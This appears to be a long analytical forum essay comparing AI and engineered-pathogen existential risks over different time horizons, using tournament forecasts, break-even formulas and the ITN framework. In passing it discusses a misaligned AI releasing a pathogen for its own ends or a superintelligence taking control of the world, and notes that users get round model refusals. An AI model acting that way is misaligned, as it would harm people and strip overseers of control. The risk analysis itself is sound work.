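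The EA Forum page also argues that most existential risk must come from transitions, since human activity causes far more of it than nature does. This argument holds only if human-made risks are mainly transition risks, and nuclear war and engineered pandemics both seem to be counterexamples.

### When the order can change

Two constant annual risks keep the same order over every period. Call them *a* and *b*, and let *a* be the larger. Then 1 − *a* is smaller than 1 − *b*, and it is still smaller after each has been multiplied by itself any number of times:

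(1 − a)^n < (1 − b)^n

These are the chances of getting through *n* years without each event. The cumulative risks are 1 minus these chances, so the cumulative risk from *a* is larger whatever *n* is.

The ratio between the two risks can still change a great deal. An annual risk of 1% is ten times an annual risk of 0.1%. Over a century, they add up to 63% and 9.5%, a ratio of less than seven, and over a thousand years to almost 100% and 63%. Counting a longer period shrinks the ratio but doesn't change which risk is larger.

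The same proof works for risks that vary over time, as long as one is higher every year. The cumulative ranking can therefore reverse only if at least one annual risk changes enough for the two to cross. Anyone who says that pathogens are the larger risk this decade and AI the larger risk this century is also claiming, at least implicitly, that the annual risks will cross.

The cumulative risks cross later than the annual ones. Suppose pathogens carry a constant risk of 0.1% a year, and AI carries none for ten years and 0.2% a year after that. AI becomes the larger annual risk in year 11, but the cumulative risk from pathogens is about one percentage point higher by then, and AI's doesn't catch up until year 20. Annual and cumulative risk are both reasonable to compare, but people often don't say which they mean.

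### The 2022 tournament's forecasts by date

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best published source for this comparison, because its participants gave separate AI forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Those forecasts are too old to use as current estimates, but they show how forecasters divide a risk between earlier and later years.

The organisers needed a way to reward accuracy on questions that nobody could check for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback about accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-run outcomes that stand in for long-run ones. For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions of the others' answers were closest scored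 higher. The hope is that someone who thinks carefully enough to predict the answers of a careful group will also judge the question itself well.

The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports. It includes the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war because they also cover all three dates.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
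| AI kills more than 10% of humanity: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10%: superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction from AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons: superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The last three rows show, without further assumptions, that the period can change the ranking even when the forecasters and the two causes stay the same. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. They still thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by all three dates, though the ratio fell from 50 to less than two.

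Dividing up the periods shows why. The superforecasters' risk of an AI catastrophe works out at about 0.001% a year up to 2030, 0.036% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.028% a year after that. For the AI experts the rates are 0.04%, 0.24% and 0.15%. Both groups had the annual risk rising steeply and then falling back, as one would expect from a transition. The superforecasters' nuclear rate stays between 0.04% and 0.07% a year throughout, much like a state risk. (These rates are only approximate, since the difference between two medians need not be the median of anybody's differences.)

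### The reversal between AI and engineered pathogens

For engineered pathogens, the tournament's forecasts for its two highest thresholds, catastrophe and extinction, cover only the whole period to 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction, and the biorisk experts gave 3% and 1%. Comparing these figures with AI forecasts for earlier dates requires an assumption about how much of the pathogen risk falls in each part of the century.

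The simplest assumption is that the pathogen risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.8% is then about 0.01% a year, or 0.08% by the end of 2030, compared with their 0.01% for AI. The table applies the same arithmetic to all the forecasts. Its pathogen figures for 2030 and 2050 come from this calculation, since nobody in the tournament forecast them.

| Event and group | Larger risk by 2030 | Larger risk by 2050 | Larger risk by 2100 |
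|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | Pathogens, 8 times | AI, 2.5 times | AI, 2.7 times |
| Extinction: superforecasters | Pathogens, 10 times | AI, 8 times | AI, 38 times |
| Catastrophe: experts | AI, 1.1 times | AI, 4.6 times | AI, 4 times |
| Extinction: experts | Pathogens, 5 times | AI, 3 times | AI, 3 times |

The ranking reverses in three of the four rows, and in the fourth the two causes start nearly level. If AI risk builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' figures imply that AI overtakes pathogens in about 2033 for catastrophe and within a year of 2030 for extinction.

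An even spread suits a state risk, but many people who worry about engineered pathogens expect the danger to grow as the technology improves. If the annual rate instead rises in a straight line from zero in 2023, with the same total by 2100, the cumulative risk grows with the square of the time elapsed. The first 8 of the 78 years then contain only (8/78)², or about 1%, of the century's risk, which removes the pathogens' early lead. On the superforecasters' figures, the risk of a pathogen catastrophe by 2030 is 0.0084%, slightly less than AI's 0.01%, and the two extinction risks are almost equal. On the experts' figures, the risk from AI is twice as high for extinction and eleven times as high for catastrophe.

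Neither assumption is obviously right. Engineered pathogens rank above AI for the period to the end of 2030 if a large enough share of their risk for the century falls within it. On the superforecasters' figures, that share must be more than 1.25% for catastrophe and more than 1% for extinction. On the experts' figures, the threshold is 2% for extinction and nearly 12% for catastrophe, which is slightly more than the period's share would be if the risk were spread evenly over the century.

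The nuclear forecasts give a rough idea of what these people might have answered. The superforecasters placed 12.5% of the century's risk of a nuclear catastrophe before the end of 2030, but only 1.4% of the century's risk of extinction from nuclear weapons. They apparently thought that existing weapons could kill a tenth of humanity but that killing everybody would take something more. If they thought about pathogens in the same way, their risk of a pathogen catastrophe by 2030 would have been 0.1%, ten times their figure for AI, and their risk of extinction would have been 0.00014%, about 1.4 times their figure of 0.0001% for AI.

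Nuclear weapons are only a loose comparison, since thousands of warheads exist and nobody is known to have a pathogen that could kill 800 million people. But the comparison suggests that ranking pathogens above AI in the early years is fairly safe for catastrophe and could easily be wrong for extinction. The arguments about extinction support this, because the most plausible routes to it depend on inventions nobody has made yet.

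### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The experts' rows are the weakest in the table. They compare about 30 AI specialists' views of AI with seven biorisk specialists' views of pathogens, and people in each field may overrate or underrate the danger they study. Williams reports that the biorisk group began with 14 people, including eight graduate students, and that the organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so the group doesn't represent the field. Every group in the tournament, including experts from other fields, put biological risk below AI and nuclear weapons for the century as a whole, which offers some reassurance.

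The superforecasters are more numerous, but their estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by a factor of about ten during the tournament. If the earlier estimate is spread evenly over time, pathogens would be about a hundred times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 and still slightly more likely by 2050. By 2100, AI would be about four times as likely as pathogens to do so, instead of 38 times. The ranking would still reverse, but about twenty years later than with the final estimate.

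Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, has not settled whom to believe. Hadshar notes that forecasters who scored better tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. The AI experts' 0.24% is a twelfth of the figure for all AI experts and well below the biorisk experts' 1% for pathogens. If a reader trusted that top fifth, the ranking in the experts' extinction forecasts would not reverse, and pathogens would lead in every period. But that group had only five people. Superforecasters also owed their better scores to predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

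Some of the rise in forecast AI risk between 2030 and 2100 may also come from a change in how people forecast. Karger and colleagues, in their paper on the tournament's results, found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They think people may search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when there's less chance of embarrassment later. If so, only part of the reversal reflects when forecasters expect the danger to come.

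Outcomes will barely test the short-range figures either. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecaster who said 0.01% and one who said 0.1% will both get nearly perfect scores, although the difference between their estimates is enough to decide whether engineered pandemics rank as the greater risk.

#### What has happened to AI since 2022

AI has improved faster than the superforecasters expected, which is the clearest problem with their AI figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with results on four tests: competition mathematics problems, exam questions from many subjects, reading comprehension, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a 9.7% probability, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard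 at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

This doesn't show that the experts were also right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far and their estimates of long-run risk. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a rule that predicted no change. But the arrival date matters most for the risk by 2030, and it is also the part of the forecast that recent progress bears on most directly.

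The tournament also asked whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which allows a rough correction. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and gave an AI catastrophe by the same date a 0.01% chance. If all of that risk came from AGI, their forecasts imply about a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 given that AGI arrives by then. The experts' figures, 9% and 0.35%, imply about 4%.

This comparison keeps the superforecasters' 1% and changes only the timeline. Their pathogen risk, spread evenly, is about 0.04% from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, so AI is the larger risk if AGI has more than a 4% chance of arriving in those four years. The long timeline described earlier gives about a 6% chance if it is spread evenly up to 2039, and probably somewhat less, since most people expect the chance to rise over time. The two risks are then about equal. The short timeline gives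 at least a 35% chance by the end of 2027 alone, which makes AI more than eight times as dangerous as pathogens over the four years.

This calculation is crude because a catastrophe might come years after AGI arrives, and better AI might also raise the risk from pathogens. But someone could share the superforecasters' low estimate of the danger from AGI and still reject their ranking for 2030 because they expect AGI sooner.

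#### A later forecast for ten years

In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of several causes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. This is about 800 times lower than the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, so the estimates can be compared with one another but not with the tournament's.

| Cause | Chance in ten years | Lowest and highest forecast |
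|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Biological or chemical accident | 2.4% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |

Here the risk from AI is higher than the risk from human-caused biological disasters. The period is only two years longer than the one over which the tournament's superforecasters seem to have rated pathogens the higher risk. The AI risk is 4.5 times the risk from biological weapons alone and about twice the risk from weapons and accidents together, although the accidents include such things as contaminated food and unsafe new drugs. A natural pandemic is more likely than either an AI catastrophe or a human-caused biological disaster.

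One of the six people who answered on AI explained how they reached their estimate. They gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it did and 20% if it didn't. The two cases contribute 28% and 12%, for a total risk of 40%. Nearly a third of that total came from the case without superintelligence, mainly through misuse or wars fought with AI. Two others put the total risk from AI at 1% and 2%, no higher than the group's figure for biological weapons.

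The categories also overlap. A biological weapon invented by an AI and used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. Only three people answered the questions about biological weapons and accidents. These forecasts, like the tournament's, predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so they are more useful as evidence that the ten-year ranking was already in dispute by 2024 than as current estimates.

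### A break-even formula

A simple model shows how the ranking depends on the timeline. Assume that advanced AI, while it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving in every year. Call that rate λ. The chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is e^(−λt). The median wait *M* is the time at which this chance falls to one half, so

λ = ln 2 / M

or about 0.69 divided by *M*. If catastrophe follows arrival with probability *d*, and without delay, the annual risk from AI before arrival is λ × *d*. Let *h* be the constant annual risk from engineered pathogens. The two are equal when

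M = d × ln 2 / h

If the median wait is shorter than this, AI is the larger annual risk today. If it is longer, pathogens are.

For example, *h* could be 0.05% a year, which is close to the annual rate implied by the superforecasters' 4% chance by 2100 of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. *d* must then be the chance that advanced AI kills that many people, so that the two risks are comparable. If *d* is 10%, the break-even wait is 139 years, so AI is the larger risk even for someone who expects to wait a century. If *d* is 1%, the break-even wait is 14 years.

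| Annual risk from pathogens | Break-even wait if *d* is 1% | If *d* is 10% | If *d* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2 years | 23 years | 116 years |
| 0.05% | 14 years | 139 years | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 69 years | 693 years | 3,466 years |

The formula can also be turned round to give the conditional risk at which the two causes are equal:

d = h × M / ln 2

If *h* is 0.05%, a person who expects to wait 30 years must put the conditional risk above 2.2% for AI to be the larger annual risk. For a person who expects to wait two years, the threshold is only 0.14%. On a short timeline, almost anyone who takes the danger from AI seriously will therefore rank it first. Disagreement about the size of that danger affects the ranking much less than it does on a timeline of several decades, where the difference between 1% and 10% determines which risk ranks first.

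The weakest assumption is the constant arrival rate. It makes arrival as likely in the first year of waiting as in any later one, whereas most forecasters expect the chance to rise for a while. Two people can both have a median wait of 20 years, one because they give arrival about a 3.4% chance every year and the other because they are sure it will happen between 15 and 25 years from now. The first may rank AI above pathogens today, while the second gives AI no risk for 15 years and has to rank pathogens first until then. For a near-term ranking, the chance of arrival in the next few years is more useful than the median.

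### A second reversal

If AI is purely a transition risk, its total can never exceed *d*, however long people wait. The risk from pathogens has no such ceiling as long as the state that produces it continues. So even if AI leads for decades, pathogens eventually overtake it. The total from pathogens reaches *d* after

T = −ln(1 − d) / h

years. With *h* at 0.05%, this is about 210 years if *d* is 10% and about 20 years if *d* is 1%.

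These are the latest dates at which the ranking can change, because they assume that advanced AI arrives almost at once and its whole risk is already in the total. If AI arrives later, the ranking changes sooner. With *d* at 10% and a median wait of 50 years, the total risk from pathogens exceeds that from AI after about 196 years. With *d* at 1% and a median wait of ten years, it does so after only ten years, because there is still an even chance that AI hasn't arrived. If the median wait is longer than the break-even value, the total risk from pathogens is higher over any period.

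Adding an initial period in which advanced AI can't arrive makes the ranking reverse twice. Suppose nobody can build it for five years, the median wait after that is five more years, *d* is 10% and *h* is 0.05%. The cumulative risk from pathogens is higher for the first five years. The risk from AI passes it within about three months of AI becoming possible, and the risk from pathogens becomes higher again a little over two centuries later. Someone with these beliefs could consistently rank pathogens higher for the period to 2030, AI higher for the period to 2100, and pathogens higher for the next 500 years.

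The tournament offers a little evidence on whether forecasters think AI risk ends after a successful transition. Hadshar reports that in the follow-up survey, which assumed AGI had arisen by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 7%. The experts seem to have expected a dangerous transition with little risk after it, while the superforecasters placed most of the danger between 2100 and 2200.

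Two more percentage points over a century is about 0.02% a year, roughly 150 times the superforecasters' rate for extinction from engineered pathogens. At those rates, the second reversal would not happen. For the experts, one more point is about 0.01% a year, close to the biorisk experts' rate for pathogens. But the survey asked about extinction without naming a cause, so some of the later risk may not come from AI.

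The second reversal also assumes that the risk from pathogens stays the same for centuries after advanced AI arrives. That is a bold assumption, since both medicine and the tools for designing diseases would be much better by then. The 20-year figure is more believable than the 210-year figure because it relies on this assumption for a far shorter time.

One contributor to an online discussion of existential risks named a different leading risk for each part of the coming century: nuclear war for the next three years, transformative AI for years 4 to 20, either AI or a man-made pandemic for years 21 to 50, and something nobody has thought of for the rest. Because the periods follow one another, this ranks annual risks and doesn't show which cause has the largest total by the end of the century.

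The reasoning was that AI is most dangerous if it arrives before researchers have had time to work on alignment, while the danger from home-made viruses grows gradually as more people learn to make them. The first step depended on transformative AI being more than three years away, an assumption Lifland and colleagues would no longer accept. The last step is harder to fault, because someone listing the main threats to humanity fifty years before the tournament would have put nuclear war near the top but had little reason to include mirror bacteria.

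## What advanced AI does to biological risk

Advanced AI might end the danger from pathogens, either by solving the problem or by causing a disaster that makes pathogens irrelevant. It might also speed up biological research so much that the years around its arrival become the most dangerous. Estimates of the total risk from pathogens, and of how it compares with the risk from AI, depend on which of these outcomes the forecaster expects.

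### If advanced AI ends the danger

Two risks are competing risks if one happening first removes or changes the chance of the other. A patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. If doctors get better at treating heart disease, more of their patients will eventually die of cancer, even though cancer has become no more dangerous.

Suppose the arrival of advanced AI removes the risk from pathogens in the same way. Only a biological catastrophe that happens before then counts. Let *h* be the annual risk from pathogens and *k* the annual chance that advanced AI arrives, both constant. (This is the arrival rate in the break-even formula, so *k* = ln 2 / *M*, where *M* is the median wait.) The chance that the biological catastrophe comes first is

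h / (h + k)

This is because the two events have a combined rate of *h* + *k*, and pathogens account for *h* of that rate in every year.

With *h* at 0.05% a year, the cumulative risk before advanced AI arrives is 0.36% for a median wait of five years, 1.4% for 20 years and 3.5% for 50 years. Without advanced AI, the same annual risk would add up to 4.9% over a century. If advanced AI does end the biological risk, someone who expects it in about five years but quotes the century figure for pathogens is overstating that risk about fourteenfold.

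This assumption also removes the second reversal, in which pathogens overtake AI after many decades. If advanced AI causes a catastrophe with probability *d*, its total risk is *d* × *k* / (*h* + *k*), which is *d* × *k* / *h* times the total for pathogens. With *d* at 10%, the total risk from AI is 28 times that from pathogens if the median wait for advanced AI is five years, and nearly three times if it is 50 years. The two annual risks have the same ratio until AI arrives, so the cause with the higher annual risk today also has the higher cumulative risk over any period.

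The assumption is strong, however. Suppose the median wait for AI is five years, and AI causes no catastrophe but halves the annual risk from pathogens instead of removing it. The risk from pathogens over the next century is then about 2.6%, seven times the 0.36% above. Nearly all of it comes after AI arrives, in the years that the simple formula leaves out.

### If faster science raises the annual risk

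*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay posted on an online forum, argues that a short wait may also be more dangerous per year. If AI packs a hundred years of scientific progress into ten, people acquire dangerous knowledge sooner, and governments have less time to notice new dangers and respond. The author accepts that AI scientists might be safer than human ones for a given amount of research, but still expects the risk per year to rise.

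Readers of a shorter post, *Bio-risk and AI*, doubted that research would speed up so much. One commented that computational scientists had used machine learning for years without drastic gains, and expected language models to help mainly with paperwork such as grant applications. Another replied that predictions of slow AI progress had done badly over the previous decade. Advanced AI, as defined here, could do far more than paperwork, but research would still have to wait for cells to grow and animals to fall ill, which would slow both attackers and defenders.

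The effect on the total is easy to work out, because the formula can be rewritten as

hM / (hM + ln 2)

The chance that pathogens strike first depends only on the product of the annual risk and the median wait, so it stays the same if the wait falls to a quarter and the annual risk quadruples. The table starts from an annual risk of 0.05%.

| Annual risk multiplied by | Median wait of 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
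|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.7% | 15% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 13% | 27% |

A fivefold increase therefore makes a five-year wait slightly more dangerous than a 20-year wait at the present rate (1.8% against 1.4%). The five-year wait is still safer than a 50-year wait at the present rate, and it would take a tenfold increase to make them equal.

The survey by Parry and colleagues estimates that AI's help would double the annual risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* estimates a fivefold rise, and Righetti's scenario has a nearly sevenfold rise. All three multipliers are for epidemics that kill about 100,000 people or more, and they measure the effect of AI helping an attacker, not of AI speeding up science in general. Applying any of them to a disaster that kills 1% of humanity is guesswork. The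 table also applies the multiplier from the first day, although most of the acceleration would probably come near the end of the wait.

### If the risk rises before it falls

The 2026 essay replies to people who argue that synthetic biology will eventually let somebody kill everyone, that an aligned superintelligence could prevent this, and that humanity should therefore build one quickly despite the danger.

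The author's first premise is that nobody can make an extinction-level pathogen today. Even a malicious scientist with the best training available would fail, because humanity doesn't know enough. The author thinks humanity would probably learn enough within a hundred years without AI. If AI speeds up science tenfold, that could happen by 2036.

The next premise is that AI companies can't prevent this by making their models refuse to help with weapons. Even a perfectly obedient model that did only legitimate research would add to public knowledge, and the author thinks it impossible to advance biology while leaving out just the parts a weapon-maker needs. Users also find ways round refusals, and at least one competitor will probably release a less careful model, but the author considers these problems minor.

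On this view, therefore, AI can speed up biology safely only if it controls what people do with the results. A superintelligence could do that by taking control of the world, but then humans would no longer be in charge. The author finds it little more appealing for an elected government to control the AI while the AI controls everyone else. The risk from pathogens therefore rises from the time AI can speed up research until something can suppress the danger completely. That period is short only if AI goes very quickly from useful to all-powerful, which leaves the least time to work on alignment.

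Suppose the annual risk from pathogens rises tenfold, to 0.5%, during the transition to advanced AI. The cumulative risk is then about 1% over a fast, two-year transition and 9.5% over a slow, twenty-year one. If the fast transition also carries a 20% risk of an AI catastrophe on the same scale, the slow one is safer overall only if it brings the AI risk below about 12%. People who expect it to do so can still prefer a slow transition after counting the extra biological risk.

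#### Defences and steering

The essay's weakest step is its claim that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant. It argues that the ability to build an extinction-level pathogen will go from roughly zero to something above zero, however good the defences are. That is true of the ability to build one, but the chance that its release would kill everybody depends on the defences, and a risk barely above zero would not change many plans.

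One commenter complained that the essay describes AI speeding up biological research but not the institutions that manage it. The commenter's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Developers who get such a model slightly before attackers can fix the weaknesses first. A reply to the post *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right* similarly points out that narrow AI tools that help people make weapons also speed up many defensive technologies.

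Another of the essay's readers agreed about software but doubted that the lesson applies to biology. Defenders against something like mirror bacteria would have to protect the whole living world. This reader also thought the United States was worse prepared for a pandemic than before Covid, with lower trust in health authorities and smaller budgets. A company can send out a software fix within hours, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics even if an AI designs it in an afternoon. So research on biological defences may well keep up with the threats while deployment falls behind.

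In a more constructive reply, a commenter accepted that speeding up all of science raises biological risk, but objected to treating AI as a single thing that people can only speed up or slow down. Developers could collect data and train models specifically for defence. Governments could use AI to watch for early signs of weapons work and to detect hazards as they appear. The commenter thought this would gain a lot of time, though not unlimited time, and wanted checks on these systems, such as proof that they monitor only biology. The essay shows that general acceleration is a poor way to reduce biological risk, but it doesn't show the same for selective acceleration of this kind.

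#### Whether the capability already exists

The premise that nobody can make an extinction-level pathogen today is also disputed. One commenter guessed that any state willing to spend about $100 million has been able to make one for decades, but that none has because none wants the world to end. Nobody in the discussion offered public evidence for this, and someone suggested that publishing the details would alarm the authorities. The poor results of the Soviet weapons programme are evidence against it.

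If the commenter is right, though, AI would add to the danger mainly by spreading an existing ability to terrorists, not by creating new knowledge. Refusals and other safeguards on AI models would then address the main problem, whereas the author treated their failures as minor. The present risk would also be higher than the essay assumes, which would make waiting for a protective AI more dangerous.

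The same commenter thought the argument proves too much. The commenter guessed that the internet at least quadrupled the relevant risks by making it easier for people to become radicalised, find accomplices and buy equipment, yet few would say in hindsight that governments should have shut it down in 1995. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats an increase in risk as sufficient reason to stop a technology, but it doesn't make the increase any less real. A fourfold rise in a very small annual risk would probably not show up in thirty years of records.

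Few forecasts cover the period around AGI's arrival. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 54 forecasters gave a 5% chance, with a range of 1% to 10%, that an engineered pandemic will have infected one billion people by five years after AGI (*Will an engineered pandemic have infected one billion people?*, 2024). The question counts infections, not deaths, so a mild engineered virus could qualify. It also combines the years before and after AGI, so the forecast doesn't show whether the forecasters expect the risk to rise or fall when AGI arrives.

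### When delay helps

Hurrying to build advanced AI makes sense only if the risk from waiting exceeds the benefit of more time to prepare. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the two. McAleese assumed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving alignment would take about 50 years.

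McAleese compared this with the other existential risks, using Toby Ord's figures. Natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add only about 0.003% a year. Counting only these risks, delaying AI by one year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. Engineered pandemics and other dangerous technologies, including unforeseen ones, pose a much larger risk of about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that if those risks are larger than the AI risk, or growing, developing AI sooner might reduce the total risk.

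The comparison between 8% and 10% isn't quite the right test, because a decision to wait one more year depends on what changes in that year. Let *a* be the risk from superintelligence if it arrives now, *a′* the risk if it arrives a year later, and *g* the annual risk from everything else. Waiting improves the chance of survival if

a − a′ > g × (1 − a′)

The last factor is there because another catastrophe only makes things worse if AI would have gone well. If *a* is 50% and *a′* is 49%, waiting helps unless the other risks exceed about 2% a year. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% is only 0.09% a year.

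The table extends McAleese's assumptions to longer delays, with the AI risk falling in a straight line from 50% to zero over 50 years. It gives the total risk of an existential catastrophe from any cause up to and including the arrival of superintelligence.

| Delay | Other risks of 0.003% a year | 0.09% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 40% | 41% | 46% |
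| 25 years | 25% | 27% | 42% |
| 50 years | 0.2% | 4.4% | 39% |
| 100 years | 0.3% | 8.6% | 63% |

Waiting helps in every column for the first 50 years, and after that it only adds risk. In practice, delay would probably stop helping before the AI risk reached zero, because researchers solve the easier problems first. Once another year of alignment research lowers the AI risk by less than about 0.03 percentage points, the reduction is smaller than Ord's estimate of the annual risk from engineered pandemics alone.

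The guess of one point a year is the weakest number in the model, but waiting would still help at first even if that guess were about ten times too high. A more serious problem is that a delay might not lower the AI risk at all. McAleese warns that if computers keep getting cheaper while AI development is paused, many small groups, and not only large companies, may eventually be able to build a superintelligence. A war during the delay could also make cooperation on safety harder.

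The 2026 essay also considers the timing of a pause, which the model leaves out. If developers paused before AI could speed up biology much, the risk from pathogens would stay near today's level during the pause. If they paused after AI had made weapons easier to build but before anyone had set up good defences, the world would remain at its most dangerous point throughout the pause. McAleese, like the reader who proposed steering AI, wants to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. This would make waiting less dangerous, but McAleese admits that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

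### Which cause an AI-assisted pandemic belongs to

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by the non-profit NTI, describes a February 2025 exercise in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, an extremist group used AI to engineer a new virus that infected 850 million people and killed 60 million. Someone ranking global risks could count those deaths under either engineered pandemics or AI. The same problem arises if a misaligned AI releases a pathogen for its own ends.

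Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) counts both biological attacks made with an AI's help and pathogens that an AI releases as dangers from AI. A survey of experts in Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* (2026) also counts AI-assisted attacks this way. Its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, is above 20% without efforts to reduce the risk. Most estimates of biological risk include AI-assisted attacks too, but they are less consistent about pathogens that an AI releases. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, for example, the test is whether an engineered organism caused the disease.

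| Estimate | A person attacks with an AI's help | A misaligned AI uses a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk*: human-caused epidemics | Included | Probably excluded |
| Righetti: lone attackers | Included | Excluded |
| 2022 tournament: engineered pathogens | Included | Unclear |
| 2022 tournament: AI | Unclear | Included |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: engineered organisms | Included if the organism is engineered | Unclear |

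The tournament's figures for AI and engineered pathogens may overlap, in which case adding them together would count some disasters twice. Hadshar reports that forecasters named biological weapons among the means an AI might use to kill people, alongside nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Biorisk experts gave higher overall risks from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, but similar answers about laboratory leaks and about attacks by states or other groups. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a deliberate release by an AI, which the definition of a non-state attacker as a person or an organisation might not cover.

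*AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right* tries to estimate the overlap between AI risk and biotechnology risk. It uses Metaculus forecasts of what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. The shares add up to 132%, including 34% for AI and 27% for biotechnology. The author guessed that about half of the biotechnology share, or roughly 15 points, also belonged to AI. The table shows how the comparison changes depending on how those points are counted.

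| Where the shared 15 points go | AI | Biotechnology | Larger cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 34% | 27% | AI, 1.3 times |
| AI only | 34% | 12% | AI, 2.8 times |
| Biotechnology only | 19% | 27% | Biotechnology, 1.4 times |
| Neither | 19% | 12% | AI, 1.6 times |

The ranking reverses even though no one has changed their view of the danger. The 15 points are only a guess, and the author doubted them because they would make up nearly half of the AI risk. Different people answered each question, so the shares could add up to more than 100% even if the categories didn't overlap. The shares also change over time. Metaculus' *If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to biotechnology* (2018) has since stood at 23%, with a range of 15% to 35%. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) quotes 46% for AI in May 2023. The AI question asks about an "artificial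 intelligence failure-mode", which leaves unclear whether misuse counts, since a model that gives a terrorist the help he asked for has worked as he intended.

A sensible rule for adding up risks is to classify a pandemic by who decided to attack. It counts as a biological risk if a person did, even with an AI's help, and as an AI risk if an AI did. Attacks by an AI belong under AI risk because, as one reply to the forum post argues, a misaligned superintelligence would have many ways to harm humanity, so blocking the biological one might not save anybody. Ajeya Cotra, who has compared the two causes as priorities, believes the biological estimates she relies on follow this division.

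However, the rule counts a growing share of AI's effects as biological risk. In Righetti's scenario, 85% of the annual risk of an epidemic would exist only because of AI. A separate category for AI-assisted attacks would make this share visible. FAS (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, already treats biology, AI and their convergence as three areas of risk.

Estimates of what prevention can achieve need to account for overlap between measures. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI models might each be enough to stop the same attack. If so, donors can reasonably credit either measure with the lives it would save on its own, but adding the two benefits would count those lives twice.

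## From annual risks to priorities: importance, tractability and neglectedness

A donor with a million dollars, or a graduate with forty working years ahead, can change a large risk only slightly. They need to know how much good their own contribution would do, which isn't always greatest where the risk is largest.

### The ITN formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the ITN framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. He was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and 80,000 Hours credits his work in particular for the version it uses. Each factor is a ratio:

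importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose a problem carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and receives $100 million a year. An extra $1 million increases its funding by 1%. If that solves 0.05% of the problem, it lowers the risk by 0.005 percentage points.

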